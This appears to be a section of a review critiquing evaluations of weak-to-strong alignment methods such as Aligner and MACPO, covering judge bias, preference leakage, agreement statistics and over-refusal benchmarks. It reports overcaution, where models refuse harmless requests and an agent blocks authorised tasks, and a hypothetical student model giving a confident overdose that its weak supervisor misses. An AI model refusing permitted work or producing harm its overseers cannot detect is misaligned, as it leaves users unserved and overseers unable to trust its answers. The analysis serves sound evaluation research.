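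*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), by Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, found that judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy or safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following. These tests used judges from 2024 or earlier, as did most of the weak-supervision experiments. Newer judges may be better, but that doesn't make the older scores more reliable.

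### GPT-4 helped train Aligner and then judged it

GPT-4 helped write the corrections used to train Aligner. If Aligner picked up GPT-4's phrasing, it might win comparisons because the judge favours that phrasing.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this problem *Preference Leakage*. They trained student models on text from one model and had the same model, or a relative of it, judge the results. The judges were biased towards students trained on a related model's text, and this bias was harder to detect than a judge's preference for its own writing. *Stream Aligner* has the same weakness, because GPT-4 was one of its three sources of corrections and also judged its chat results.

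Any bias the GPT-4 judge has toward its own style is probably least of a problem when GPT-4 is also the upstream model. The judge then compares GPT-4's own answer with a small model's rewrite of it, so the bias should help the original at least as much as the rewrite. When the upstream model is Alpaca-7B or Vicuna-33B, only the corrected answer resembles GPT-4's writing, so the bias could favor the correction.

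Ji and colleagues ran blind human comparisons, and the results closely matched GPT-4's verdicts. This is the best evidence that leakage didn't produce the main results. But if GPT-4 doesn't detect some kind of harm, its corrections won't remove that harm, its verdicts won't penalize it, and ordinary annotators may miss it too.

### What the human checks measured

Ji and colleagues also report agreement rates of 80% to 85%, which are easy to mistake for agreement between GPT-4 and people. GPT-4 first gave a verdict with its reasoning, crowdworkers verified it, and quality inspectors checked a sample. The rates compare the groups of people who did the checking:

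| Groups compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Quality inspectors and the research team | 85% |
| Quality inspectors and crowdworkers | 82% |
| Crowdworkers and the research team | 80% |

None of these figures shows how often a person would have reached GPT-4's verdict without seeing it first. People who review the same verdict and argument will tend to agree with each other, even if the argument is wrong. This may be why the rates are so much higher than the 61% to 62% agreement that annotators reached when comparing answers for BeaverTails. The gap could also arise because Aligner's drafts and corrections differ more clearly than the BeaverTails answers did.

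Raw agreement also looks impressive when one verdict is very common. Suppose two people each call the corrected answer safer 90% of the time, but at random. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases without reading anything. The usual fix is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

With 82% agreement, kappa is 0 in this example, but it would be 0.64 if the two verdicts were equally common. Ji and colleagues don't give separate rates for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a reader can't tell which case is closer.

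Lyu and colleagues hired people with undergraduate degrees to compare answers on 100 prompts from each of their three test sets. They don't report how often these evaluators agreed with one another. But they had GPT-4o make the same kinds of comparison, so its results can be set beside the human ones. The figures are MACPO's wins minus its losses per 100 prompts, with GPT-4o first and humans second:

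| MACPO against | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | +54 / +62 | +44 / +27 | +59 / +75 |
| Self-rewarding | +67 / +69 | +60 / +47 | +26 / +40 |
| SFT with the student's answers mixed in | +84 / +88 | +73 / +55 | +73 / +89 |

GPT-4o gave MACPO a larger lead than people did on harmlessness, by 13 to 18 points, and a smaller one on PKU-SafeRLHF, by 14 to 16 points. These differences cancel out in the average over the three test sets, which overstates how closely GPT-4o and the humans agree by putting them within about two points of each other in every row.

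With 100 prompts, a single gap of this size could be chance. The gaps are consistent across all three rival methods, but they aren't independent because every comparison uses the same MACPO student. The instructions may explain part of the gap on harmlessness. Human evaluators were told that a harmless model should refuse to take part in harmful behavior and give safe, neutral responses, while GPT-4o's prompt didn't define harmlessness. MACPO won clearly by either measure, so the ranking is reliable, but the size of its lead on harmlessness is less certain.

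### A harmlessness score needs harmless requests

A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. On prompts that try to provoke harm, it would look close to perfect, and only a test with harmless requests would expose it. Here is an invented comparison of three models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound risky:

| | Untrained model | Well-trained model | Model that refuses everything |
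|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 60 | 95 | 100 |
| Harmless requests answered | 98 | 92 | 0 |
| Net win rate on harmlessness against the untrained model | – | +35% | +40% |
| Average of the first two rows | 79 | 93.5 | 50 |

The useless model wins on harmlessness, and the average puts it last. (The net win rates count only the harmful requests and assume that the well-trained model fails only where the untrained one does.)

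A separate helpfulness score can reveal excessive refusal only if the same student gets both scores and the helpfulness prompts are ordinary requests. Most of Aligner's helpfulness prompts in BeaverTails and HarmfulQA were provocative, so refusal remained a plausible explanation for some of its safety gains. Lyu and colleagues appear to have trained a separate student for each dataset, since they used only the helpfulness-trained models on MT-Bench. Their harmlessness student could therefore have become less likely to answer ordinary questions without any of their scores showing it. Yang and colleagues' accuracy tests can't detect refusal because the student never writes an answer.

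Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) designed *XSTest* for this problem. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama2-70B-Chat, the upstream model in several correction experiments, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. XSTest would show whether a corrector made such a model more useful by replacing needless refusals, or caused a less cautious model to refuse needlessly.

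*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) does the same on a larger scale, with 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts. Across 32 models, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. Newer models still have this problem, at least as agents. In the 2026 AgentBoundary tests, GPT-5.5 blocked nearly all forbidden actions but completed fewer than a third of the authorised tasks.

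### Finding harm that the supervisor can't recognize

Needless refusal is fairly easy to test for, because anyone can see that a question about a Python process is harmless. Harmful answers that look fine to the weak supervisor are much harder to detect. For example, if a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a small child, a strong model might reply warmly and clearly with ten times the safe dose. A small model used as a labeller would probably prefer this to a hesitant answer with the right dose, and a 7B reward model might too.

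A judge could also miss the wrong dose in the answer about the medicine. Ji and colleagues' harmlessness prompt for GPT-4 mentions misinformation but mostly covers aggression, discrimination and offensive language. The answer contains no offensive language, and GPT-4 would have to know the correct dose to notice the error.

To catch answers that the supervisor misjudges, an evaluation needs a more reliable source of truth than the supervisor. This could be a pharmacist, a reference table, or a program that runs the stronger model's code and checks it for security holes. A larger judge model helps only if it is accurate on the subject, and it shouldn't have supplied any of the training data.

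The evaluation must also test whether the supervisor can tell safe answers from dangerous ones. The researchers could show it pairs of such answers on each topic, record where it fails, and report the student's harm rate separately for those topics. Yang and colleagues came closest to this by sorting their test pairs according to what the weak and strong models knew. Osooli and colleagues found a way to look for blind spots without a ceiling model, though it still requires human labels. Both studies measured preferences between existing answers, but here the student would have to write its own.

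A strong ceiling, meaning a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers, is also necessary. If it gives the same overdose as the weakly supervised student, the error comes from a gap in the strong model's knowledge rather than from weak supervision. If it gives the correct dose, the supervision probably caused the student's error. Several training runs of each would show whether the difference is more than chance.

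Such a test would also need more prompts than most of these studies used. If one answer in 200 is dangerous in this way, a sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing none, and it takes about 600 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. These answers would change the average harmlessness score by only half a percentage point, which is far smaller than the margin of error in any of these experiments. The evaluation should therefore concentrate on topics where the supervisor is known to fail, and experts should read the answers one by one.
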